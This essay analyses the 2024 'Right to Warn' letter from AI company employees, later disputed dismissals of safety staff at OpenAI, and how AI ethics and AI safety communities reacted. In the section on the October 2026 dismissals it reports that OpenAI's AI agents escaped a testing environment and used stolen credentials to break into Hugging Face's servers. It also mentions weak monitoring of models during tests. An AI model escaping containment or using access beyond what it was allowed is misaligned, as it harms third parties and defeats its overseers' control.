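Suppose the engineer whose company cut short its biological tests wants to write a newspaper article. The third demand would let her argue that AI companies, including her own, put launch dates before safety. Her employer might dislike the article, but a competitor would learn nothing from it.

She would be much more persuasive if she could write that managers had stopped a six-week test after ten days, but that fact is confidential. The fourth demand would let her publish it without fear of dismissal or a lawsuit, but only "after other processes have failed".

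The wording of the two demands overlaps. The third makes an exception only for "trade secrets and other intellectual property interests", and the length of the test probably isn't a trade secret. Read literally, the third demand would let her reveal it at once, while the fourth would make her try other channels first. The signatories presumably meant the fourth to apply, since otherwise they had little reason to write it. But the fourth has no exception for trade secrets. The signatories accept only that nobody should release confidential information "unnecessarily", so an employee could publish a secret training method if the public could not understand the danger without it.

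### The fourth demand, step by step

An employee who wanted to rely on the fourth demand would have to answer four questions:

1. Is her concern "risk-related"? If not, the demand does not protect her.
2. Does the company have an adequate process for taking concerns anonymously to its board, to regulators and to an independent expert organisation? If not, she may go to the public straight away.
3. If such a process exists, has she tried it? If not, she should do so before going public.
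4. If she has tried it, did it fail? If so, she may publish the confidential information that her warning requires, and the company may not punish her.

In June 2024, no frontier AI company was known to have a channel that reached all three recipients. If OpenAI had accepted the fourth demand when the letter came out, any employee with a risk-related concern could apparently have published confidential information immediately. The company could have ended this freedom by building such a channel.

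The fourth demand would apparently let employees without a proper channel disclose confidential information to the public. The signatories write that these employees should stay free "to report their concerns to the public", without mentioning confidential information at that point. But they must have meant to include it, since the third demand already covers concerns that reveal nothing confidential.

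Three words in the demand are open to dispute. One is "adequate". A company might call its process adequate because reports can reach the board. An engineer could reply that the letter names three recipients, and the text would support her. The dispute would be harder to settle if reports could reach all three but the independent organisation employed two people and took six months to answer.

The word "failed" is harder to interpret. The engineer might report the ten-day test, and a board committee might consult several biologists, who conclude that ten days was enough, but she might still think they are wrong. If her disagreement is enough to make the process a failure, the process only delays publication. But if a process fails only when nobody replies, a company can prevent failure by sending a refusal. The signatories also set no deadline, so the model might go on sale before the committee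 meets.

"Risk-related" is a broad term, and its breadth matters more when the information is confidential. An employee who thought a new image generator would put illustrators out of work might claim the right to publish the company's launch plans. Few signatories would probably defend that, but their wording does not rule it out.

The letter does not say who decides whether a company's process has failed. The company would rarely find that it had, but letting an employee decide would give her control over all the company's secrets. The independent organisation might decide, though it could have to judge its own handling of the original report. Most likely, a court or an arbitrator would decide after the company had dismissed the employee and she had sued.

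### Joshua Achiam's objections

Joshua Achiam, an OpenAI research scientist, opposed the letter but called its spirit "sensible" and thought that some whistleblower protection had to exist. In posts that thezvi quotes, he argued that the signatories were asking for a policy that would "in effect give safety staff carte blanche" to disclose whatever they judged necessary, which he called "obviously crazy". He wrote that a promise limited to discussions of risk "without confidential material" would have been enough.

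"Carte blanche" exaggerates the demand as written. The signatories accept that employees should use an adequate process first and reveal no more than they need to. But Achiam was closer to the truth about the demand's immediate effect, because no company had such a process and employees would apparently decide whether their own concerns qualified.

Achiam also warned that leaks from frontier AI companies could be "outright dangerous", however good the intentions behind them. The evidence that would convince the public can also be the most harmful to publish. An employee who wants to prove that a model can help design a pathogen may have to reveal which questions produced the alarming answers, and one who exposes poor security may show thieves where to break in.

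Achiam's remaining objection was that product teams would stop inviting safety staff to meetings if safety staff might later attack a launch in public. Safety staff need those meetings to learn what the product teams are planning. In a post that TIME quoted, he wrote that colleagues had to know safety staff would "keep their confidences", and that the letter was "a massive crack in that foundation". If he was right, the fourth demand would partly defeat itself, because employees who were freer to warn the public would know less about their companies' plans.

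Amanda Askell, who worked at Anthropic, replied that colleagues had asked for her views on the ethics of planned launches, knowing that she might delay or stop them. She wrote that they did not want to launch a product with a serious problem and trusted her to be reasonable. This is good evidence that a product team can welcome someone who is able to obstruct it. But Askell was describing objections made inside the company, and Achiam was also worried about what safety staff might say outside it. A team may accept a colleague who tells it to wait but still avoid one who might publish its documents. Askell's experience also comes from one company, where people already trusted her.

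The case for trust also depends on a company's leaders. William Saunders told TIME that Sam Altman was "very uncomfortable with oversight and accountability" and put himself on every body that might supervise him, including the board and its new safety committee. Two members of the reconstituted board, Larry Summers and Bret Taylor, had written in the Economist that they found Altman "highly forthcoming". The directors could observe him more closely, but they had recently restored him to the board and had reason to defend that decision. Saunders wanted a system that did not require the public to work out which chief executive had the best character.

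### The defence of the fourth demand

Jacob Hilton began his defence with the promises companies make to the public. He used the example of hurried safety tests to argue that outsiders could not tell whether a company was keeping its voluntary commitments, and that the company had no incentive to reveal a breach. An employee who disclosed one publicly might lose her job and have to pay damages.

Hilton's argument is a strong reply to Achiam's suggestion that employees should discuss risk without confidential material. The engineer's company has publicly promised six weeks of testing, but whether it kept that promise is confidential. Under Achiam's version, she could discuss the dangers of biological weapons in general but could not reveal that the company had broken its promise. But the argument does not show that she must be able to tell the public. Letting a regulator or an independent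 auditor check the test records would also make the promise credible, at less risk to the company's secrets.

Saunders and his fellow signatory Daniel Ziegler defended the demand as a way to get such a channel built. According to thezvi's summary of their posts, they wanted a procedure that people would actually use, and companies were unlikely to create one unless they faced a consequence for not doing so, which would be employees' freedom to go public. On this view, the fourth demand would have succeeded if companies had built good channels and no employee had ever needed to go public. But companies had to agree to the demand first, and a company that did not want to build an independent channel had even less reason to promise its staff immunity for leaking.

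thezvi, the blog of Zvi Mowshowitz, accepted the first three demands, though he wished the signatories "good luck with the third". He thought that the fourth, as written, would do more harm than good. No promise to forgive a leak would be credible, in his view, and the threat of leaks would damage the companies' work. He preferred a "duty to warn" to a right. Someone who was certain that disaster was near should break the rules, publish, and accept the punishment.

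One advantage of that arrangement is that an employee who expects to lose her job will think hard about whether she is right, and outsiders will take her more seriously because of what she has given up. But the size of the sacrifice depends on her circumstances as much as on the danger. A wealthy researcher with other job offers risks little by speaking up, even if she is wrong, while a junior engineer whose visa depends on her employer may keep quiet even when her evidence is excellent. The duty also works badly for moderate dangers. Few people would give up their jobs to report a test that ended early, even though the public would benefit from knowing.

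Mowshowitz wanted some limits on how companies could punish employees. He distinguished dismissing an employee from taking her equity or suing her, and thought it "highly reasonable" to ask that companies not sue people or have them blacklisted for raising the alarm. This may be the most useful suggestion in the dispute. It would spare a product team from working beside someone who had published its secrets, without threatening that person with financial ruin. It would also give former employees, who made up eight of the thirteen signatories, most of what they needed, since companies can no longer dismiss them.

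### What a narrower demand could achieve

The signatories could have proposed a promise that companies would find much easier to accept. A company might agree not to sue people for publishing confidential information if they reasonably believed that it revealed a serious danger, had reported it to a regulator or a named independent organisation at least 30 days earlier, and had left out technical details that would help someone copy, steal or misuse a model. They could skip the waiting period if the harm was likely to come sooner.

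This would answer most of the complaint about carte blanche. A deadline would replace the vague word "failed", a named organisation would replace "adequate", and a court can assess whether a belief was reasonable. The danger of leaks would be smaller but would remain, because an employee may misjudge which details are harmful, and nobody can take back details once they are public.

Distrust between colleagues is harder to fix by redrafting, because people react to what they think a colleague might do, and few will have studied the exact terms. But financial companies still employ accountants and lawyers who can report fraud to the Securities and Exchange Commission, so a limited right to report outside the company does not make cooperation impossible. A right to address the whole public is a bigger threat, so Achiam could fairly say that the comparison is inconclusive.

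The narrower promise would also leave the engineer unprotected, because she knows that a test was too short but not that the model is dangerous. To cover her, a company would have to protect reports that it had broken a published safety commitment as well as reports of serious danger. Bullock and Arnold's warning about state legislation applies here too, since the company could then reduce its exposure by making vaguer commitments.

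However the commitment is worded, an employer can still dismiss a critic and give another reason. Most of the dismissals at OpenAI since 2024 have led to disputes about the real reason.

### Leopold Aschenbrenner and his memo to the board

Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI dismissed two months before the letter, says he received an official warning for sending the board his memo on weak security. According to thezvi's summary of a podcast interview with him, he said the memo argued that the company did too little to protect its models and methods from spies, especially Chinese ones, and that human resources told him this worry was racist and unconstructive.

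OpenAI's official reason for dismissing him was that he had leaked a different document, a set of ideas about safety that he had shared with outside researchers about six months earlier. He says he had removed the confidential parts. When he asked what was confidential, he says, the company pointed to a line about planning for AGI in 2027 or 2028, a timetable he considered public. OpenAI also accused him of not being forthcoming because he could not remember everyone he had sent the document to. He had declined to sign the employees' letter supporting Altman the previous November, and says interviewers asked him about his loyalty before the dismissal.

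OpenAI had not responded to these claims when Mowshowitz wrote, more than a week after the interview. In July 2024 a spokeswoman told the New York Times that the concerns Aschenbrenner had raised were not the reason he left.

The third demand lists the board as a proper recipient of concerns. If Aschenbrenner is right about the warning he received, OpenAI punished exactly what the signatories later asked it to allow, even though he had kept the information inside the company. The document he sent to outside experts is a less clear case. The third demand would protect him only if he had left out trade secrets, and the public has not been able to compare the version he sent with the original. The fourth demand applies to neither document because he published neither while he worked there.

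### The safety executive dismissed in January 2026

The senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026 had objected to a product launch, though the company says her objection had nothing to do with her departure. She was arguing against a launch from inside the company, as Askell described. The letter is oddly weak on this kind of internal criticism. It lists the public, the board, regulators and independent organisations as recipients of concerns, but leaves out managers and colleagues, whom most employees tell first. Only its general request for "a culture of open criticism" would cover an executive who speaks up in a meeting. If her account is correct, even that modest form of criticism was unsafe at OpenAI, but if the company's is correct, the case has no bearing on the letter.

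### The three researchers dismissed in October 2026

The most important test followed an accident that OpenAI revealed in July 2026. A swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI let two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, examine its internal records of the incident, as described in NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). METR published a detailed report in late August.

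Around 1 October OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff. Tomek Korbak had been METR's technical contact for the investigation. Mikita Balesni had also worked on it, and was trying to get AI companies to agree on limits on models whose reasoning people cannot monitor. Jasmine Wang helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* (2026) said the three had fought to keep the workings of AI systems visible and to let outsiders examine them.

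OpenAI said that "a thorough investigation" had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). It told NPR that each of the three researchers had broken the rules more than once and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. The company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", as Chan (2026) reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. It added that its work required "a high degree of trust", an argument Achiam had also made in 2024. But it did not disclose what any of the three had done, and Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, found that it alleged a pattern of misconduct without giving specific reasons.

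The researchers gave their side on 8 October. In their letter to OpenAI's safety bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, wrote that they did not believe they had ever dealt with outsiders beyond the mandates of their jobs. Their individual explanations differ:

| Researcher | What OpenAI gave as the reason, by the researcher's account | The researcher's reply |
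|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR. The company told him this orally and gave no details. | Talking to METR was his job, and he tried to follow policies that the company was still writing during the investigation. |
| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations, which he took to imply that he had leaked intellectual property. | He never shared the company's intellectual property. He removed sensitive details from documents, consulted his managers and believed that senior leaders supported the work. |
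| Wang | She accessed an executive's email. | The executive had given her access for recruiting, and the IT department had not removed it when she asked. She opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes. |

The three also denied leaking information for a September article in The Information, a technology news site, about a technique that might make OpenAI's models harder to monitor. They had heard rumours that they had shared a memo meant for the board, but wrote that nobody at the company had ever accused them of this directly.

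Later reports suggested what OpenAI may have had in mind. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* that the company reportedly dismissed the researchers after checking their personal phones and finding disappearing Signal messages exchanged with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) reported that OpenAI suspected them of leaking model designs, and that the dismissals followed the arrest of an OpenAI engineer for allegedly bugging a room where executives met. If that is accurate, the company had good reason to worry about its secrets that autumn.

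Disappearing messages are weak evidence either way. Someone leaking a model design would want them, but so would a careful researcher discussing a security breach, since a thief would find less on a stolen phone. They also erase the record that might have cleared the researchers. OpenAI's suspicion may have been sincere but wrong. Redwood's part in the investigation gave the researchers a reason to talk to someone there, but it doesn't show that they were authorized to tell Greenblatt everything they did.

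Koch and his co-authors consider the dismissals hypocritical. On 12 September Altman had called "employee-like access" for independent evaluators "a great idea", and at the end of the month OpenAI's president signed an agreement with the White House that committed companies to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. Two days later, OpenAI dismissed Korbak and the others. The timing is awkward for the company, but a promise to give evaluators access does not authorise each employee to decide what evaluators should see. It does oblige the company to tell employees what they may share. The researchers write that policies were changing during the investigation, and they recommended, among other things, that OpenAI state clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations. In an internal memo the company gave to NPR, a research leader agreed "strongly" with their recommendations and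 denied that OpenAI dismissed people for raising concerns.

The third demand would have protected the researchers if they shared only what their jobs required, because METR and Redwood are independent organisations with relevant expertise, but not if they passed on model designs, which are trade secrets. The fourth demand would not have helped either, because it covers disclosures to the public and these conversations were private. Outsiders cannot tell what was shared because they have not seen the messages, which may no longer exist. OpenAI could still help settle the question without publishing secrets by giving the three researchers written reasons and letting an independent person review the evidence.

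Other employees have to decide how to behave before anyone settles the question. Korbak et al. wrote that their former colleagues had become "afraid to speak" and that staff had to guess where the line was. Korbak et al. are not neutral, though they had presumably heard from people who still worked at OpenAI. Even if OpenAI acted in good faith and had excellent grounds, an employee who sees three safety researchers leave without a clear explanation may decide to talk less to outside evaluators.

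On 29 October twenty Democratic members of the House of Representatives, led by Greg Casar of Texas, wrote to Altman about the case. They asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why that justified dismissing them. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups, and wanted Altman to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information. They gave him until 13 November to answer 11 sets of questions, Constantin reported.

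The same letter contains perhaps the best evidence so far for the fourth demand. Citing the New York Times, the lawmakers wrote that two OpenAI employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face breach, that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly replied that testing had to move quickly so the models could ship on time. OpenAI did not mention these warnings when it answered an earlier letter from Casar in August.

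If the report is right, the two employees had identified a specific danger, told people with the power to fix it, and received an answer that put the schedule first. Under the letter's terms, they could then have gone public because OpenAI had no adequate independent channel, and they could have done so without revealing how any model worked. It can't be known whether a public warning would have prevented the breach, but it would at least have given customers, regulators and Hugging Face itself a chance to react. A regulator with the power to inspect OpenAI's tests, the alternative Mowshowitz preferred, might have achieved the same thing more safely.

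### Open criticism in 2026

Disputed dismissals alone give too bleak a picture. On 28 July 2026, soon after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing the automated development of AI. Wang had coined the term "pacing". Korbak and colleagues counted more than 1,100 signatories, including 394 from OpenAI.

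All four current OpenAI employees who signed the 2024 right-to-warn letter did so anonymously. Two years later, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, its chief research officer, Mark Chen, and its head of safety, Saachi Jain, signed an open letter from frontier lab employees, according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Anthropic endorsed that letter, and its chief executive and several co-founders signed it. Achiam also signed. This support makes his claim that AI companies let their employees worry about the technology in public look stronger, at least for worries that the leadership shares.

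Signing a letter alongside the chief scientist takes much less courage than signing one against the company's wishes. "Pacing the Frontier" was a request to the government. Its signatories did not have to accuse their employers or reveal confidential information, so the letter tests only the easiest part of the third demand. An employee can safely sign it and still be afraid to say that her company failed to monitor a particular model. Wang lost her job about two months after the letter came out, but there is no evidence that her part in it was the reason.

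NPR reported that the Hugging Face breach contributed to the resignation of a researcher at Anthropic, who then gave dire warnings about where the technology was heading. The warnings drew attention from members of Congress and others outside the industry, and in September several executives of leading AI companies joined calls to slow development. So a former employee can still attract attention with a general warning, as Kokotajlo did in 2024. Employees who resign no longer have to fear dismissal, but they are still bound by confidentiality and can no longer see what the company does next.

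## How AI ethics and AI safety audiences received the letter

*A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* drew both support and criticism from people in both AI ethics and AI safety. Its supporters agreed that employees should be free to criticise their companies, but disagreed, then and later, about which dangers those employees should warn about.

### Whom the organisers hoped to reach

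Jacob Hilton wrote on the day of the launch that he hoped for support from "the FAccT, open source and catastrophic risk communities", in a post that thezvi reproduced. FAccT, short for fairness, accountability and transparency, is the leading academic conference on AI ethics, and was meeting in Rio de Janeiro that week. The open-source community wants AI models that anyone can download and change, and many of its members suspect that warnings about catastrophe will lead to rules only the largest companies can afford to follow. The FAccT and open-source communities both had reasons to distrust the catastrophic risk community. Hilton argued that the problem was not "specific to any one flavor of risk or harm". Daniel Ziegler made much the same point when he spoke to the Associated Press about fairness and job losses.

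Several of the letter's signatories, including Ziegler, had ties to effective altruism, according to the Associated Press story in Newsday. Some followers of the movement give to malaria charities, while others believe that preventing human extinction matters more than almost anything else because it would protect everyone who might live in the future. Donors connected with the movement have paid for much AI safety research.

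Outside their research, the three endorsers were also best known for warning about the risk of extinction from AI. In May 2023 Hinton, Bengio and Russell signed a one-sentence statement that put this risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* also lists the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the signatories. An AI ethics researcher could reasonably have read the 2024 letter as another extinction warning and its opening reference to inequality as a courtesy.

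### The AI ethics researchers who came first

The signatories write, "We are not the first to encounter or speak about these issues," but they don't name their predecessors. The best known of these were AI ethics researchers at Google.

Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who led Google's Ethical AI team, wrote the paper *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* in 2020 with the linguist Emily Bender and others. They warned that large language models, the technology behind chatbots, use a great deal of energy, absorb prejudices from their training text, and write so fluently that readers credit them with understanding. Google told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google employees from it. She replied with conditions for staying, and in December 2020 the company announced that it had accepted her resignation. Gebru says she never resigned and that Google fired her. Google said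 the paper had ignored relevant research. More than 2,000 Google employees signed a protest.

Google fired Mitchell in February 2021. She had been using a program to search her work messages for evidence of how the company had treated Gebru. Google accused her of moving confidential documents and other employees' private data outside the company.

The next month, a group of Google employees published an open letter asking Congress to strengthen whistleblower protection for AI researchers. They argued that existing law did too little for technology workers who wanted to expose harmful products. They also asked academic conferences to turn down Google's money and refuse papers that company lawyers had edited. So people concerned with AI ethics had identified the gap in the law three years before the OpenAI group did, but they wanted lawmakers to fill it, while the later group appealed to the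 companies.

The 2024 demands would have helped Gebru more than Mitchell. *Stochastic Parrots* discussed the risks of a technology, drew on published research, and revealed no trade secrets. A company that had accepted the third demand would have had trouble justifying an order to withdraw the paper. But Gebru had also complained about how Google treated women and minority staff, and Mitchell was collecting evidence about the treatment of a colleague. The third demand covers only "risk-related concerns" about a company's technologies. Many disputes in AI ethics have been about discrimination at work as well as discriminatory software, and the signatories' demands did not address workplace discrimination.

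Hilton gave these predecessors more credit than they received in the letter. He wrote that the group was following "in the footsteps of many others", and directed employees to the Signals Network, a nonprofit that supports whistleblowers, and to the Tech Worker Handbook. Ifeoma Ozoma, who created the handbook, had accused her former employer Pinterest of racial discrimination. She then helped pass a 2021 California law that stops employers from using exit agreements to hide unlawful discrimination and harassment. The letter's first demand would give similar protection to warnings about AI.

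Casey Newton of Platformer saw a pattern in these cases. A technology company hires idealistic people to build safeguards, supports them for a while and then loses interest. Some of them speak out, and the company breaks up their team and says the team's work is now everybody's responsibility. Newton cited Gebru at Google and Frances Haugen at Facebook as earlier examples. OpenAI's superalignment team fits the pattern as well as any team concerned with present harms does.

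### Support from sceptics

Mitchell had not been easy for AI safety campaigners to win over. In March 2023 an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI models. Some of its critics, TIME noted, were progressives in AI who thought talk of an apocalyptic future distracted from harms that AI companies were already causing. The letter cited *Stochastic Parrots* in its support, but Mitchell, Gebru, Bender and their co-author Angelina McMillan-Major publicly objected. They wanted rules that would make companies reveal how they built their systems and stop them from exploiting workers.

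Fourteen months later, Mitchell was much kinder to the OpenAI group. In Fast Company's *OpenAI insiders’ latest open letter is a warning against AI*, she said the new letter differed from earlier ones because it dealt with accountability inside the companies. She placed it in a tradition of technology workers coping with being "on the lower end of a power differential". She said a public letter is sometimes all people can do once they have "exhausted all other avenues". Her reasons don't depend on a view about AGI, and they all apply to what happened to her at Google.

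Mitchell also thought the letter was less vague than most such letters, which tend to settle for language that everyone in a large coalition can accept. This is true of its demands about retaliation and equity, but less so of "risk-related", an undefined term that looks very much like a coalition's compromise.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who thinks the industry oversells large language models, also supported the letter. In *Passing along this scoop from Kevin Roose*, he wrote that he "fully" endorsed its four recommendations. He gave no reasons, but his endorsement included the fourth, which many people in AI safety could not accept.

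NYU Stern's *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024), published the day after the letter, cited the OpenAI group's complaints about recklessness as further evidence that companies should test products properly before releasing them. The business school's human rights centre had recently made that recommendation in a report on risks such as biased content and political misinformation. The report quoted a Microsoft vice president, Yusuf Mehdi, who had said in 2023 that "you can't build the perfect product in a lab". The article asked readers to press Congress for regulation but did not discuss the letter's four demands. Even so, people worried about AGI had become allies of a kind to people worried about misinformation by supplying them with an argument.

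Gebru, Bender and the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, do not appear to have commented publicly on the letter, but this does not show whether they supported it. Mitchell told Fast Company that she had not signed several open letters she agreed with, because there were so many that they had begun to blur together. Andrew Brodsky, who studies workplace communication at the University of Texas at Austin, made a similar point about readers, who "only have so much attention".

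The Decoder mentioned in its report on the letter that Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused researchers such as Hinton of fearmongering. LeCun is sometimes counted among the letter's opponents, but this accusation doesn't show that he opposed it. Someone who thinks Hinton is wrong about extinction can still want employees to be able to say what they know, including that a danger is exaggerated.

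### The complaint that the letter lacked substance

Kristian Hammond, who directs the Center for Advancing Safety of Machine Intelligence at Northwestern University, wrote in *The Open Letter* that he had expected a warning about the dangers of AI but found a letter about regulations and contracts. He wanted to read about bias and inequality, misinformation, and loss of control, the same risks the letter lists, in the same order. His criticism did not favor the priorities of either AI ethics or AI safety. He thought the signatories should have described the harms, whatever the consequences for themselves.

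Hammond compared the signatories unfavourably with the rebels in the film *Spartacus*, who stand up one after another to claim their leader's name. "What are they so worried about?" he asked, adding that if OpenAI took all their money they could write books. He had a point about public information, since by June 2024 OpenAI had told former employees that it did not intend to enforce its nondisparagement agreements, and the signatories could have written several pages about its conduct without revealing a secret. But confidentiality agreements apply to books too, and insiders who can't use what they learned at work have little to add to what outside experts can write. The comparison also rather supports the case for protecting people who speak out, because the Romans in the film crucify the men who stand up. Daniel Kokotajlo, moreover, had already done what Hammond asked by putting most of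 his family's wealth at risk.

Newton, who had called the charges thin, thought the signatories failed to connect "high-level hand-wringing" with particular products and decisions. He wrote that they had surprisingly little to say about what safe development would look like in practice. He preferred a 165-page paper that Leopold Aschenbrenner published the same day, which set out a path from GPT-4 to superintelligence and the dangers along the way. Newton also admitted that the AI safety argument had begun to bore him, because language models had so far done more funny things than frightening ones. He still concluded that employees should be able to talk about the risks they saw.

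Some of the detail missing from the June letter came later. In September 2024, the signatory William Saunders told a Senate subcommittee that for long periods, security flaws at OpenAI would have let him or hundreds of other engineers steal its most advanced models. Including such a specific charge would have made the letter much harder to dismiss.

Other readers doubted the industry's warnings altogether. A New York Magazine article that Zvi Mowshowitz quoted on his blog, thezvi, in June 2024 argued that OpenAI's leaders had talked about the end of the world to raise money and stopped once investors wanted profits. "The apocalypse was just another pitch," it concluded. A reader who believes this will not be persuaded when the letter cites AI companies' own warnings as evidence of the danger. Mowshowitz replied that all the examples came from OpenAI and that Anthropic still took the problem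 seriously. The article's theory also doesn't explain why Kokotajlo risked money by repeating the warning.

The known reactions to the letter fit Newton's prediction badly. He expected it to be a "Rorschach test", in which people saw whatever they already thought about AI safety. Those who feared extinction would welcome it, and those who didn't would see it as another warning without evidence. But Mitchell and Marcus, who had little patience with the industry's claims about its technology, supported the letter, and Joshua Achiam, who cared about AGI risk, opposed it. A handful of people who chose to comment cannot represent two communities, but their reactions show that a reader's opinion about extinction did not determine their opinion about the letter.

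### Unease within AI safety

Most of the public support still came from people in AI safety. Jeffrey Ladish, an AI safety researcher, found it "heartening" that employees were asking for transparency. He had been frustrated by how little anyone at OpenAI explained when the board removed Sam Altman in November 2023, and had attributed this to social pressure. After the revelations of May 2024, he thought the company's agreements had been a bigger factor. His explanation is probably right for people who had already left by November. Those still at the company had not yet signed exit agreements, but they had a confidentiality agreement and a large tender offer to consider.

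The unease centred on the fourth demand, about confidential information. Achiam's objection concerned trust between colleagues. Mowshowitz asked why any company would employ safety researchers who announce that they may leak its secrets. He also quoted a commentator, identified as Anton, who summed up the demand as a right to spread confidential information "if the vibes are off". Mowshowitz thought this summary unfair, although he opposed the demand himself.

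People in AI safety had practical reasons to be more nervous about the fourth demand than people in AI ethics. Many of them work at frontier AI companies or, like Beth Barnes of METR, at organisations that test those companies' models with their permission. By 2024 some of the most prominent AI ethics researchers had already lost this kind of access. Gebru had founded her own research institute, and Mitchell had moved to Hugging Face, which shares models openly. These researchers had less to lose if leaks made companies more secretive. This difference in access probably explains more of the disagreement over the demand than differing views on extinction do.

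### Agreement without a ranking of risks

Suppose two engineers work at the same AI company. One discovers that its hiring tool marks down women who took time off to raise children, and the other that its newest model gives useful advice on growing a dangerous virus. If the company can afford only one more researcher, they will disagree about which problem that person should study. Neither is likely to persuade the other, because the answer depends on how to compare a harm that is certainly happening with a much larger one that may never happen.

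Both engineers have signed the same confidentiality agreement, though, and the same managers can dismiss them. Any ranking of risks leaves somebody with less, because research money and lawmakers' time are limited, but a promise not to punish employees who give warnings helps both engineers without taking anything from either. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls this kind of bargain an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people accept a practical rule without agreeing on why it is right.

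Some people in AI ethics think that a warning about extinction does harm even if nobody acts on it, partly because it makes the company's product sound impressive. Employees who were free to speak would give more of these warnings and, judging by who signed the letter, might give mostly these. An AI ethics researcher who supports the letter's four demands therefore has to believe that what she learns about biased products and skipped tests will outweigh the harm from more extinction warnings.

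The signatories also left open several questions on which the two communities might disagree. They want employees to be able to report to "an appropriate independent organization with relevant expertise". An organisation that tests models for dangerous capabilities could assess the advice about the virus but might know little about employment discrimination. A civil rights group would have the opposite problem, so a company that chose only one of the two would be ranking the risks after all.

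The letter's four commitments would not protect many of the people whose treatment concerns AI ethicists, because they apply to a company's "current and former employees". The Kenyan workers who labelled disturbing text to help OpenAI's software recognise such material worked for Sama, an outsourcing company, so OpenAI would have owed them nothing under the letter's wording. A reader who commented on Marcus's post raised a similar concern about Scale AI, which also supplies human feedback to AI developers, and complained that it revealed very little about its work.

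Exposing hype might not count as raising a "risk-related" concern either. Sceptics such as Marcus often want to know whether a product works as well as its maker claims. An employee who revealed that a heavily advertised model had failed half its internal tests would be doing the public a service, but her concern would not obviously qualify unless relying on the model could harm someone.

A right to warn also does not determine how anyone should respond to a warning. If the two engineers published their findings, one might want a law on discrimination and the other a halt to training larger models. They would then again compete for the same legislators' attention.

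### *Not for Private Gain*

A second open letter, *Not for Private Gain* (2025), soon tested whether the two communities could work together on something more substantial than the freedom to speak. It asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop OpenAI from removing its business from its nonprofit's control. According to Obsolete's *OpenAI Alums, Nobel Laureates Urge Regulators to Save Company's Nonprofit Structure*, the letter's main authors were Page Hedley, a lawyer who had worked at OpenAI, and two campaigners, Sunny Gandhi and Tyler Whitmer.

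Mitchell, Hinton and Russell signed it, but Bengio did not. Ten former OpenAI employees signed, including Hedley, Hilton and Kokotajlo. Lawrence Lessig, the 2024 group's lawyer, also signed. The more unusual signatories included the economists Joseph Stiglitz and Oliver Hart, a Catholic social justice organisation and Arturo Béjar, who had led work on protecting users at Facebook.

The signatories based their case on charity law. OpenAI's founding documents committed it to making AGI benefit all of humanity, and the attorneys general could enforce that duty while the nonprofit was in charge. Under the proposed structure, the directors in charge of the technology would have to consider shareholders' profits, and only shareholders could sue them for striking the wrong balance. Readers could accept this argument without deciding whether AGI was likely to kill people or only to enrich a few investors.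 To describe the dangers, the signatories mostly quoted OpenAI itself, including its warning of "drastic accidents, and societal disruption". The 2024 letter had also cited the companies' own statements about risk.

The signatories expressed very different motives in their separate statements. Nisan Stiennon, a former OpenAI employee, wrote that the company "may one day build technology that could get us all killed". Hinton, another of the group's pessimists, said only that he would like OpenAI to carry out its mission "instead of enriching their investors". Luigi Zingales, an economist, argued that a limit of 100 times the original investment hardly stopped the company from raising money, so the real purpose of the change must be to escape its duty to humanity. Mitchell's signature means that she supported the request, but not necessarily that she shared Stiennon's fear.

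OpenAI answered that its nonprofit would become stronger. Goldman (2025) reported in *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG* that a spokesperson compared the planned structure with that of Anthropic, "where some of these former employees now work". The group replied that none of the former OpenAI employees who had signed worked at Anthropic.

Mitchell was probably the coalition's only signatory with a comparable reputation in AI ethics, and shared distrust of OpenAI may have united the group as much as any principle did. That distrust did not unite them all behind Elon Musk, who was suing OpenAI over the same plan. Hedley told the Associated Press, in a story carried by Newsday, that some signatories supported the lawsuit while others were "understandably cynical" about a man who owned a rival company. Hinton said he was glad of an effort that did not involve Musk.

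A disagreement among OpenAI's critics that spring provides a better test. Earlier in April, more than 50 Californian nonprofit leaders had asked the state's attorney general to make sure that OpenAI's nonprofit received a fair price for what it gave up, which could pay for charitable work. *Not for Private Gain* replied, in effect, that no price would be fair, because a nonprofit meant to keep AGI safe could not do so with a large bank balance and no control. The nonprofit leaders cared mainly about how the charity's wealth could help the public, while *Not for Private Gain* focused mainly on who would direct the technology.

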